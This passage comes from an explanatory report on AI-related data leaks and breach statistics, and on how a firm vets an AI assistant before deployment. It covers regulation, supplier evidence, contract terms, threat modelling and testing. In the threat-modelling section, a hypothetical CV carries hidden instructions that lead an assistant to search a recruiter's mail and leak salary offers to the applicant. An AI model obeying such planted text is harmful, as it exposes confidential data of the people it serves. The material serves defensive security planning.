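These percentages measure different things. An employee who uses an approved assistant forty times in a month and a personal account once counts in full towards Netskope's 47% but adds almost nothing to Cyberhaven's figures. Netskope's 47% includes 9% who used both kinds of account, so about 38% used only personal ones. Netskope's and Verizon's figures both fell over the year, from 78% and 72% respectively, but Netskope's fell far more steeply. The spread of company-approved tools is a likely cause, as the share of Netskope's AI users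 with an account managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%.

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 45% of employees use an AI tool, authorised or not, on a company device at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly presents the 45% as employees using unapproved "shadow AI". Multiplying each year's share of regular users by the share on non-corporate accounts suggests that roughly 30% of employees regularly used AI through such accounts, up from 11%. By that estimate, the release is about right that shadow AI use tripled, but it overstates the level by half.

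Employees can also expose data without typing anything. Verizon found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and these extensions often collect and keep information about the pages a person visits. Nearly three-quarters of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions, according to Gomez. If an employee opens an internal site while one is running, the extension may send some of the site's contents to a company the employer has never heard of.

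### From exposure to harm

Self-reported exposure is lower than these records suggest. If the average employee enters sensitive data every three days, almost every company that uses AI has exposed some, in the loosest sense. Yet only 47% of the 400 security decision-makers in BlackFog's November survey said they had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. They must have meant something narrower, probably an event that somebody noticed and worried about. McCague (2026) announced the result in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* for BlackFog, which sells a 30-day audit of companies' AI exposure.

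Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reports that only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Many therefore had little to check their answers against. Although 98% had a policy on AI use, 35% had a written rule about what staff must not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing it. A company in that position may report no exposure because it has no way to detect it.

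Of those affected, 77% said an approved tool was involved, or about 36% of all respondents. This doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones. In Cyberhaven's records, about two-thirds of ChatGPT use and three-quarters of Gemini use was through corporate accounts, so most exposures through those two tools would involve a company account even if every use were equally risky.

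Broader wording produces larger numbers, which is how a July 2026 report could find an AI-related "incident or vulnerability" at four in five organisations. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and nearly every organisation that runs software has some. In Verizon's data on about 12,200 organisations, 89% had flaws that attackers were already exploiting somewhere and that came from a single family of programming errors known for 30 years. The combined figure counts an organisation with one badly configured AI tool and no attack the same as one that lost its customer database.

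Verizon's definition of a breach is much stricter, requiring confirmed rather than potential disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. If a payroll clerk pastes a staff list into a personal chatbot account to sort it, the monitoring software logs a violation and the chatbot's supplier now holds a copy, but the people on the list are harmed only if someone later misuses it. Most such cases probably involve no later misuse, although nobody can say so for certain.

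Verizon reports 858,440 alerts about AI tools, compared with 766 breaches in which insiders misused their access in any way, out of more than 22,000 breaches in all. The comparison is rough, because the alerts and the breaches reach Verizon by different routes. Verizon also collects cases in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which makes outside attackers more prominent in the data. The line between a violation and a breach is not always clear either, since Verizon counts it as a breach when an employee emails company data to a personal account. Even so, few pastes into AI tools seem to become known breaches.

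IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications. That rate can't be generalised to all companies, because the study excludes those that avoided a breach.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the study covered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the share of security incidents involving shadow AI (AI tools employees use without approval) more than doubled to 43%. An unapproved tool can be involved in an incident without causing it, and as more employees use such tools, more incidents will involve them by coincidence.

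IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of all the breached organisations had access controls on AI models and data. If IBM measured the same thing both times, roughly half of those whose breach did not involve AI lacked these controls too. The difference still suggests that access controls are a weak spot. IBM traces many of the AI-related breaches to familiar faults, such as compromised connections between programs and badly configured cloud services, rather than to flaws in a particular model.

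Prompt injection attacks cost the organisations IBM studied $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM measures each cost factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation, so the $900,000 difference may not be due to prompt injection. Large companies, for example, may use more AI and also have more expensive breaches.

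### How attackers use AI

Attackers used AI in one in four of the breaches IBM studied, up 56% from an implied share of about 16% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The article puts the average cost of a breach at $6 million, but IBM's own figure is $4.99 million. The higher figure may be the average for AI-driven breaches alone, since IBM says AI-driven attacks added about $1 million.

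Victims have difficulty telling whether an attacker used AI. They may recognise a faked voice, but a fluent phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The companies that run AI models can tell more easily, because they can see what attackers ask the models to do.

Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had acted against for misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. It classified their requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Of the requests about getting into a victim's systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software vulnerabilities.

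Verizon then checked how unusual the techniques were by counting the malicious programs and hacking tools already known to use each one. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most of these attackers were therefore using AI to do familiar things faster or to do what others already knew how to do. This helps defenders somewhat, because existing tools can detect familiar techniques.

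The result has limits, which Verizon partly acknowledges. A catalogue of known techniques doesn't include new ones, so "rare" here means known but seldom used. The 793 also include only people Anthropic caught, so they would leave out a skilled group that disguised its purpose or ran a downloadable model on its own machines. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 as high or critical risks, but that share could be higher among attackers it didn't catch.

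The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what the most capable attackers can do, but gives little indication of how common such attacks are. Verizon's analysts describe it as the first documented state-sponsored espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. They say the more novel cases differ because attackers link several stages of an attack together or let an AI agent make decisions about targets. The individual techniques may be old, but defenders have less time between stages.

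Phishing is one way to check whether AI has made ordinary attacks more successful. Verizon reported in its previous edition that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, yet phishing was the entry point for 16% of breaches in both years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write basic English without making their emails more likely to work. This is plausible for attacks on organisations, but Verizon's data doesn't cover fraud against individuals. The number of phishing breaches could also have grown while their share stayed the same, if other breaches grew equally fast.

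Exploitation of software vulnerabilities grew from 20% to 31% of breaches and became the most common way in. Slow repairs explain this growth at least as well as AI does. Only 20% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited almost every day were first registered in 2024 or 2025. The rest had been public for longer, so attackers had little need for a new AI model to find them. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those under known attack, down from 38%, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

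Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was also better in practice at finding flaws. The review covers what the model can do and is not evidence that criminals were doing the same, because Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations.

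Even so, by mid-November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of the people looking for flaws are defenders who want to fix them, and the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the percentage holds steady at 1.4%, the number of vulnerabilities under attack rises with the total. It would be about 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 when the total was under 50,000. Companies were already falling behind with a smaller number. In Verizon's data, the median organisation had 16 vulnerabilities from the US government's list to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. If that number keeps rising, the delay in repairs will probably matter more than whether a person or a model found the flaw.

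### What British businesses report

UK survey data don't show the rise in reported attacks that one would expect if AI were already causing many more successful ones. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier and down from 50% the year before that. The research company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of organisations for DSIT, so the figures don't depend on a security supplier.

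The share of businesses affected by the kinds of attack that AI should help most didn't rise either. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, down from 42% two years earlier, and impersonation fell from 17% to 12%. Some interviewees believed that phishing had become easier to carry out and was increasing in volume. The survey figures neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they count each affected business once, however many phishing emails it receives.

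DSIT estimates that businesses that had been victims of cyber crime experienced a median of three crimes, down from four the year before. The mean was 19, so a minority of these businesses experienced far more crimes than the rest.

Ipsos carried out the survey interviews between August and December 2025, and each covered the preceding 12 months, so some answers describe events from the second half of 2024. Most of the period covered came before the November espionage disclosure, and the survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI had not caused a surge in reported attacks by late 2025, but they don't cover anything since then.

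DSIT also warns that the survey includes only breaches and attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report. This matters most for the most serious attacks, which can be hard to detect. Phishing emails are easy to notice, but a company may never notice, and so never report, a spy who quietly reads its files for months. Only 30% of businesses monitor what users do on their systems. Skilled, quiet intrusions could therefore increase without changing the 43% figure.

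The national average understates the risk for the firm of 5,000 people considering an AI assistant, because 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and even among medium and large businesses, only the worst 5% of cases cost £10,000 or more. But the share of affected businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, and the share reporting damage to their reputation rose from 1% to 3%. DSIT doesn't attribute either increase to AI.

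The British figures and the breach reports can show opposite trends because they measure different things. In DSIT's survey, the share of businesses hit by ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data or threaten to publish it, fell from 3% to 1%. In Verizon's report, ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%. Verizon counts only breaches that someone has already detected and reported, and its collection leans towards ransomware because data on the gangs' activity is easy to gather in bulk.

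IBM's rise in AI-assisted breaches is compatible with DSIT's flat 43% for a similar reason. If a gang that used to write its own phishing emails starts using a model to write them, its breaches add to IBM's one in four, but DSIT's count of victims rises only if the gang reaches businesses it would otherwise have missed.

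## What a security assessment of an AI tool involves

An AI assistant's safety depends on which files it can open, what the supplier may do with them and how easily a stranger's email can manipulate it. The firm of 5,000 people can't learn this about its own assistant from the figures above, so a pre-deployment assessment examines each tool separately. It starts with the questions that are cheapest to answer, so that the firm can reject an unsuitable tool before paying anyone to test it with attacks.

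### Which rules are law

A firm is likely to consult official texts on both data protection and AI security. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has kept a close copy, is law but covers only personal data. The main texts on AI security are voluntary.

ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cyber security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even a "shall" binds only a firm that claims to follow the standard or has promised to in a contract. The wording favours developers on testing. A company that deploys an AI system "shall" test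 it first, with the developer's support, but the developer only "should" share the results of its own tests.

The American text, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is less settled. It is a preliminary draft for NIST, which took comments until 30 January 2026. In November the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has meanwhile replaced "AI" in the title with "SI", for super intelligence.

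| Text | Status | What it asks for before a firm deploys an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Law | An impact assessment where people face a likely high risk, security suited to the risk, and a contract with set terms |
| ETSI | Voluntary standard, adopted in December 2025 | Checks on the supplier, minimal permissions, an analysis of threats, and testing |
| Megas and colleagues | Voluntary draft | A list of security outcomes ranked by priority, including supplier checks and maps of data flows |

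Voluntary guidance can still matter after a breach. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use the NIST profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

### From a request to a map of the data

An assessment begins when the department that wants an AI tool registers it with a request stating the tool's purpose, who will use it, what it will read and what it will do without a person's approval. ETSI similarly requires organisations deciding whether to create an AI system to document the business need and the security risks.

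A register of requests misses AI added to software the firm already owns. Megas and colleagues warn that embedded AI is hard to inventory, especially in third-party products. If a routine update adds a chatbot to the expenses system, nobody files a request. The firm therefore needs a rule that switching on an AI feature counts as adopting a new tool.

A security officer then ranks the risk, which determines how much work follows. A tool that tidies up published press releases might need an hour's review. The assistant belongs in the top tier because it reads both confidential files and email from strangers. If it is later able to send messages, an attacker could use them to get stolen data out.

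Ranking matters because few people do this work. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk. The median programme assessed 50 suppliers a year for each full-time employee. Whether respondents thought they had enough staff was unrelated to this ratio, but it was related to the number of critical suppliers per employee. Teams that always felt adequately staffed averaged 5.6 critical suppliers per employee, compared with 32.9 for teams that never did.

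Next, an administrator and the privacy officer trace a single question to find out where the data goes. Suppose an employee asks what rent the firm agreed for its Leeds office. The assistant searches her mail, copies six passages into a prompt and sends it to the supplier, which passes it to the company that runs the model. The answer comes back, and the supplier stores the conversation. They map each stop, recording what data arrived, which company holds it and in which country, who can read it and when the company will delete it.

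The supplier's diagram is a reasonable start, and the firm can check part of it with a trial account and its network logs. Megas and colleagues give maps of data flows top priority for securing AI systems. They also recommend recording traffic from AI tools separately from traffic from people and ordinary automated programs. Otherwise, the assistant's searches may look like the employee's own in the logs.

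The map should also show which folders too many people can open. The manager responsible for each set of data decides whether the assistant may read it, so the head of HR, rather than the IT department, decides for the payroll folder.

### The legal duty to assess privacy risks

If the map includes personal data covered by the GDPR, the firm may be legally required to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The firm has to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out its safeguards. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the firm must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

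The example firm would almost certainly need a DPIA. European regulators' guidelines list nine signs of high risk, and processing that shows two of them normally requires a DPIA. Reading 5,000 mailboxes is large-scale processing, and the mail will include sensitive material such as sick notes and grievances. The guidelines also count employees as vulnerable, because they can't easily refuse their employer.

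A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) doesn't replace a security assessment, since it covers harm to people rather than to the firm. A leaked merger plan, for example, could harm the firm without exposing any personal data. Conversely, an assistant that makes it easy for managers to search old mail for colleagues' illnesses can harm those colleagues even if there is no attacker and every security control works as designed.

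### What the supplier's documents show

The firm then asks the supplier for evidence about its security. The usual documents differ in who vouches for them and how long they remain valid.

| Document | Who vouches for it | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The supplier | The supplier's account of its own controls | The day the supplier completed it |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An independent accountant | Whether the controls are suitably designed | A single date |
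| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | An independent accountant | Whether the controls also worked in practice | A past period, often six or twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier's system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier's system for managing the AI it develops or uses | Three years, with yearly checks |

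The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a questionnaire for AI services. The latest version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), asks suppliers about specific controls, such as whether they review their audit policies every year, and has a section where they justify their answers and give evidence. The questions follow a list of 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A supplier can use the questionnaire to assess itself, or a customer can use it to assess a supplier, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ*.

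Suppliers can also list their results in a public registry, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. At Level 1, the supplier assesses itself, and it can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge once an automated check has validated its answers. Neither step involves a third-party audit, though a hurried buyer could easily mistake the badge for one. Level 2 adds an independent assessment.

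American universities have their own questionnaire, the HECVAT. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* presents it as a single form on which a supplier describes its cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, created it with higher-education leaders and two other bodies. The current version has 321 questions, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*. The University of Massachusetts system advises suppliers to have a completed copy ready before they are asked for it, including answers about how their AI features work.

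EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) reports that the fourth version of the HECVAT questionnaire added and updated questions about AI. But the AI section is conditional, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4* (2025), so a supplier that doesn't think of its built-in summariser as AI might never answer it.

A completed HECVAT produces percentage scores, which look more objective than they are. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* reports that Socrative, a classroom quiz product, scored 89% on the institution's evaluation, 92% on high-risk questions and 83% on privacy. The workbook calculated these scores from Socrative's own responses. A university would still need to find out which answers lowered the privacy score, since a missing staff training record matters less than a vendor's right to train models on students' work.

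EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* directs institutions to evaluation sheets in the workbook, where they review the supplier's submission themselves. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026) acknowledges that this review can take a lot of time and expertise, and some reviewers have begun to try AI for it. If suppliers also use AI to draft their answers, the form could be both completed and reviewed with little human attention.

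A SOC 2 report carries more weight because an independent accountant has examined the controls, but the reader still has to check what the examination covered. The supplier writes the description of the system and chooses which subjects to include beyond security, such as confidentiality or privacy. If the period covered by a Type 2 report ended in June and the supplier launched its assistant in September, the report doesn't cover the assistant. The supplier may also have left out the company that runs the model, in which case the firm needs that company's report too. The report also lists the tests that controls failed and the controls that customers must operate themselves, and both lists deserve attention.

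An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a certification body found a working system for identifying security risks, assigning people to deal with them and checking the results. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI, including its effects on people. Each certificate has a stated scope, which may be one office or product line rather than the whole company. For ISO/IEC 27001, the firm can ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier uses and its reasons for leaving others out.

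Neither certificate shows that a product resists attack. Suppose the supplier's procedure calls for a prompt injection test before each release. The auditor picks a few releases and checks that someone ran the test, recorded the result and approved the release. If 5% of the attacks succeeded and a manager approved that rate, the supplier has followed its procedure and can keep its certificate. The auditor doesn't attack the product or decide whether 5% is too high. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as demonstrating that the management system exists, though it has an interest in saying so because it offers a further certification to fill the gap.

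The certificates do have some value for preventing leaks. IBM traced many AI-related breaches to familiar faults, such as badly configured cloud services, and a supplier that checks its configurations regularly should have fewer of these faults.

### How far to trust a supplier's own answers

Much of this evidence comes from a supplier that wants to make a sale. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI questionnaire, but its own *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) objects that buyers have to take suppliers at their word and that answers can go out of date before the buyer starts using the product. *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, goes further and argues that annual questionnaires and similar checks produce "paperwork, not protection".

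Surveys show that buyers share these doubts. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's 2020 survey, 84% of respondents said their organisations used questionnaires, and 12% relied on them alone. In 81% of programmes, at least three-quarters of suppliers claimed to meet every requirement, yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that suppliers met them, and 34% believed the answers. The Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* found that 4% of respondents were highly confident that questionnaire answers matched reality.

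These numbers should be read with caution. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and it recruited many of the 2020 respondents at its own workshops. About two-thirds worked in financial services. The fall from 14% to 4% may not reflect declining trust, since one figure concerns whether suppliers meet the requirements and the other whether their answers are accurate. The 2020 report also describes the same 81% as programmes that rarely require suppliers to fix anything, which is a different claim, because a buyer can find a fault without requiring the supplier to fix it.

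The larger problem is that both surveys measure how much buyers trust suppliers' questionnaire answers, not how accurate those answers are. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to inspect suppliers' systems and compare their findings with the answers. Buyers' distrust is some evidence that the answers are too favourable, because some of these buyers also review documents or visit suppliers, but it does not show how often the answers are wrong.

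Questionnaires can still be a useful filter, because suppliers have a reason to exaggerate their strengths but none to invent weaknesses. Suppose that 60% of suppliers delete customer data on schedule, and that all of them, along with three-quarters of the rest, say they do. A "yes" then raises the chance that a supplier deletes on schedule only from 60% to 67%, while a "no" means that it doesn't. The firm can use a short questionnaire to reject unsuitable suppliers within a day, but it should not approve an assistant on good answers alone.

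ISACA's *Five Key Considerations for Avoiding Complacency in Third-Party Security Management and Monitoring* similarly describes questionnaires as somewhat effective for baseline matters but weak for detailed ones, and advises buyers to ask for evidence and review it. For the assistant, this evidence might include a screen-share of the setting that turns off training, a recent deletion log and a summary of the latest outside security test. Asking for proof of a few important answers is probably more useful than asking a hundred more questions.

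The firm can also keep the supplier's answers as a record and include them in the contract as promises. A false answer is then a breach, and the firm may be able to leave or claim damages. The firm has to add the answers deliberately, because standard contracts often exclude anything the supplier said before signing. ISACA's *Third-Party Risk Management* suggests also adding an agreed plan for fixing weaknesses. Making the answers binding gives the supplier a reason to answer carefully, but that reason is weak if the contract caps its liability at a year's fees, and any compensation comes after the data has leaked.

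### Contract terms that affect leaks

Lawyers negotiate the contract, but the CISO should tell them in advance which terms the firm must have. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to check a supplier's terms for who owns the data and how the supplier may use it.

A ban on training should bind the company that runs the model as well as the supplier. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI's business terms ruled out using such content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agreed. Such bans can have exceptions. Anthropic's help pages exempted material that users submitted as feedback, so an employee who clicked "thumbs down" under a poor summary might have made confidential text available for training. The firm should ask whether an administrator can turn off the feedback button.

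Retention terms set how long the supplier keeps prompts, answers and any index of the firm's files. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API logs for up to 30 days to check for misuse. A court can override such limits. In May that year, a US judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected businesses that used the API. It did not affect those with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data. Firms therefore have a good reason to choose zero retention where a supplier offers it.

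The contract should also name the subcontractors that will handle the data. For personal data, the GDPR requires the supplier to get the firm's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the firm has given a general authorisation, the supplier must tell it about any changes so that it can object. If the firm's only remedy is to cancel a tool that its staff use every day, the right to object is of little use unless the notice period is long enough to arrange a replacement.

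Under the GDPR, a firm normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. The supplier must tell the firm "without undue delay", but the law sets no deadline in hours, so the contract should. The contract should also require the supplier to report leaks of confidential data that isn't personal, such as source code, because the GDPR doesn't.

The need for notice of model changes is easier to overlook, because a supplier may replace the model behind an assistant without any visible sign. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes can introduce risks that nobody can know in advance, and that the effects may be impossible to predict without making the change and testing it. ETSI recommends that developers help customers prepare, for example by giving them early access. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly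 released model. This helps a programmer who has chosen a particular model, but not necessarily an office worker whose assistant comes from another company, so the firm needs a notice clause from the assistant's supplier.

A firm of this size will probably have to accept most of a large supplier's standard terms. It can at least find out whether the supplier is allowed to change them by posting a new version online, and keep a dated copy of what it signed.

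### Listing the attacks and limiting the permissions

Security staff then list the ways someone could attack the assistant, a practice called threat modelling. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions in a CV. When a recruiter asks for a summary, the assistant follows those instructions, searches her mailbox for other candidates' salary offers and puts them in a draft reply to the applicant. The list would record the data at stake, a control that could stop the attack, and any remaining risk. The control might be to block mailbox searches while the assistant reads an attachment. The CISO decides which entries need a control before launch.

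NIST's draft taxonomy (2026) offers a common vocabulary for this work and focuses on attacks on AI agents. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

The ETSI standard is less helpful here for a firm that buys its AI tools. It requires organisations to analyse threats, but its examples mainly concern companies that train models: data poisoning (tampering with training data), model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but the requirement doesn't, so a firm that copied the examples would miss the attack most relevant to its assistant.

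The standard also has a requirement that is more useful to buyers. Developers must tell the companies deploying their systems about any threats they can't resolve, and those companies must tell users. No supplier can rule out prompt injection, so the firm should expect its supplier to say in writing that the risk remains. If a supplier claims its assistant is immune, the firm has reason to doubt its other answers.

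The attack list shows which permissions are most dangerous. ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only the access it needs, and to assess the risk of that access. The firm could begin by letting the assistant read each user's own mail and calendar and write drafts, but not access payroll or legal files or send anything. The department can ask for more access later, and whoever is responsible for the data decides whether to grant it.

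Megas and colleagues also recommend giving AI systems their own identities and credentials, so that the organisation can trace what they do. Tracing is harder when an assistant acts through an employee's access token. If the assistant opens 400 files in a minute, the log may show only that the employee opened them. The organisation should ask whether the supplier marks the assistant's actions separately, then check the logs in a trial.

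The CISO needs an export of the live settings and a test using an ordinary employee's account to confirm that the limits are in place, because a design document describes only the intended settings.

### Testing, deciding and reassessing

Before launch, the firm tests the assistant in the configuration it plans to use. It might plant a fake payroll file, send emails with hidden instructions and count how often the assistant reveals the file's contents, although this count covers only the attacks the testers thought of. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills and requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a supplier's published result alone doesn't meet the standard. The CISO should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, a department that has already announced the launch date will be tempted to argue that any score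 is good enough.

The CISO then recommends approval, conditional approval or refusal. The head of the department that wants the assistant accepts the remaining risk in writing, and a risk that could seriously damage the firm goes to the executive committee. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will still carry higher risk after an organisation has applied its controls, and its standard allows organisations to weigh the cost of those controls against the risk they are willing to bear.

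For the example firm, approval with conditions seems most sensible. The firm could let 200 people use the assistant for six months, only to write drafts, with no access to payroll and no permission to send mail. The written decision should record the assistant's version, its settings and the data it may read, because approval of "the AI assistant" could later seem to cover features that nobody examined. If the firm refuses a tool altogether, it should offer staff an approved alternative.

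Each condition of approval needs a named person and a deadline. The Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), which draws on 1,465 respondents, lists slow replies from suppliers and incomplete repairs among the problems that persist even in organisations with established assessment processes. As a safeguard, the approval can expire automatically if the supplier hasn't fixed an important fault by the agreed date.

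The firm also sets a date for reassessment, perhaps a year ahead, and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a new model, a new connection to another service, permission to send mail, a change in the supplier's terms or a security incident. ETSI requires organisations to review the threats whenever they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Where a DPIA applies, the GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes.

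Suppliers now update their models so often that a full reassessment each time would be impractical. The firm could keep a few dozen test emails from the original assessment and run them automatically after every change it learns about. If the assistant starts following instructions it used to ignore, the CISO can suspend it and investigate. Between tests, the firm depends on its logs. ETSI requires organisations to record what users and the system do, but only recommends analysing the records.

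When the firm stops using the assistant, it has to make sure that the supplier deletes its copies of the data. ETSI requires secure deletion when an organisation retires an AI system, and the GDPR requires the contract to provide for the deletion or return of personal data. The firm should ask for written confirmation that the deletion included the search index, which may hold text from all 5,000 mailboxes.

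## How many organisations assess AI tools before deploying them

An assessment like the example firm's takes up the time of security staff, lawyers and administrators, and the law requires only part of it. Survey estimates of how many organisations do anything similar vary widely. In the World Economic Forum's survey for its 2026 report, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. A British government survey conducted during some of the same months found that only 24% of businesses using or considering AI had practices to manage its security risks.

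### What the 64% contains

The 64% includes the 40% of the World Economic Forum's 804 respondents who said their organisation reviews AI tools periodically and the 24% who said it reviews them once. Another 29% said their organisation had no process, and 7% did not know.

In its main chart, the Forum adds the last two groups together and labels the total of 36% "No". It also writes that roughly a third of organisations lack any process, although only 29% of respondents said so. Among respondents who knew the answer, 69% had a process.

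"Periodically" is an odd answer to a question about checks before deployment, because a company deploys a given tool only once. People who chose it may have meant that they check tools again after launch, or that a committee meets every quarter to consider new ones. Rechecking matters because a supplier may later replace the model, and a single check reveals little about the replacement. If an adequate process must include reassessment, 40% is a better estimate than 64%, though even that depends on what respondents meant.

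The World Economic Forum calls the 40% a clear sign of progress towards continuous assurance, but there is no earlier figure for periodic reviews to compare it with, because the 2025 edition published only the shares answering yes (37%) and no (63%). If respondents that year had only two choices, the new format may have raised the total. Someone whose company had reviewed an AI tool only once might not have said it had a process, but could comfortably choose an option for one-time reviews.

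### How much of the rise is real

About 119 of the 321 respondents in the 2025 edition answered yes, compared with about 515 of the 804 in the 2026 edition. If both groups were random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 321 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 804) ≈ 0.062,

or about six points. The rise of 27 points would then lie between 21 and 33, far too large for chance to explain.

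The formula accounts only for random sampling error, however, and the Forum's respondents were not a random sample. The survey's partners also changed, as the Forum thanked ISC2 and the Cloud Security Alliance for their help in 2026, but neither was among the five organisations it thanked in 2025. People who follow the Alliance, which has a questionnaire for AI suppliers, are probably more likely than most to have a vetting process. A larger sample would not correct this kind of bias.

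A change in who answered probably can't explain the whole rise. If 321 of the 2026 respondents resembled the previous year's group and 37% of them still had a process, 82% of the other 483 would need to have one for the total to reach 64%. That is about the rate among organisations that considered themselves highly resilient, but only 19% of the 2026 respondents put their organisation in that category.

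The Forum asked about resilience in both years, so its resilience figures can be used as a second check. The middle group's rate in the last column is an estimate calculated from the other figures.

| How respondents rated their organisation's cyber resilience | Share of respondents, 2025 edition | Share of respondents, 2026 edition | Had a process to assess AI tools, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
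| Exceeds requirements | 9% | 19% | 83% |
| Meets minimum requirements | 69% | 64% | About 65% |
| Insufficient | 22% | 17% | 39% |

If the mix of respondents had stayed the same as in 2025, the 2026 total would have been about 61%. The shift towards organisations that rate themselves highly therefore accounts for only about three points of the 27-point increase.

A change in the size of respondents' organisations could account for more. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 edition, 31% of small organisations had a process, compared with 46% of medium ones and 59% of large ones. The overall figure was 37%, so small organisations must have made up roughly 60% to 80% of the sample. If their share had fallen to 40% the next year, with medium and large ones splitting the rest equally, the overall figure would have risen to 44% without any organisation changing its practice. But at the 2025 rates,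 even a sample of only large organisations would have reached 59%, so size alone can't explain the 64% either.

The real rise among organisations of this kind was perhaps 15 to 25 points, though this is a guess. The Forum asked everyone, whether or not they used AI, so its figures don't separate better vetting from wider use. A company with no AI tools in autumn 2024 had nothing to assess and might reasonably have answered no. If it bought its first assistant in 2025 and asked the security team to check it, it would have answered yes the second time without having become more careful.

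### Size and resilience

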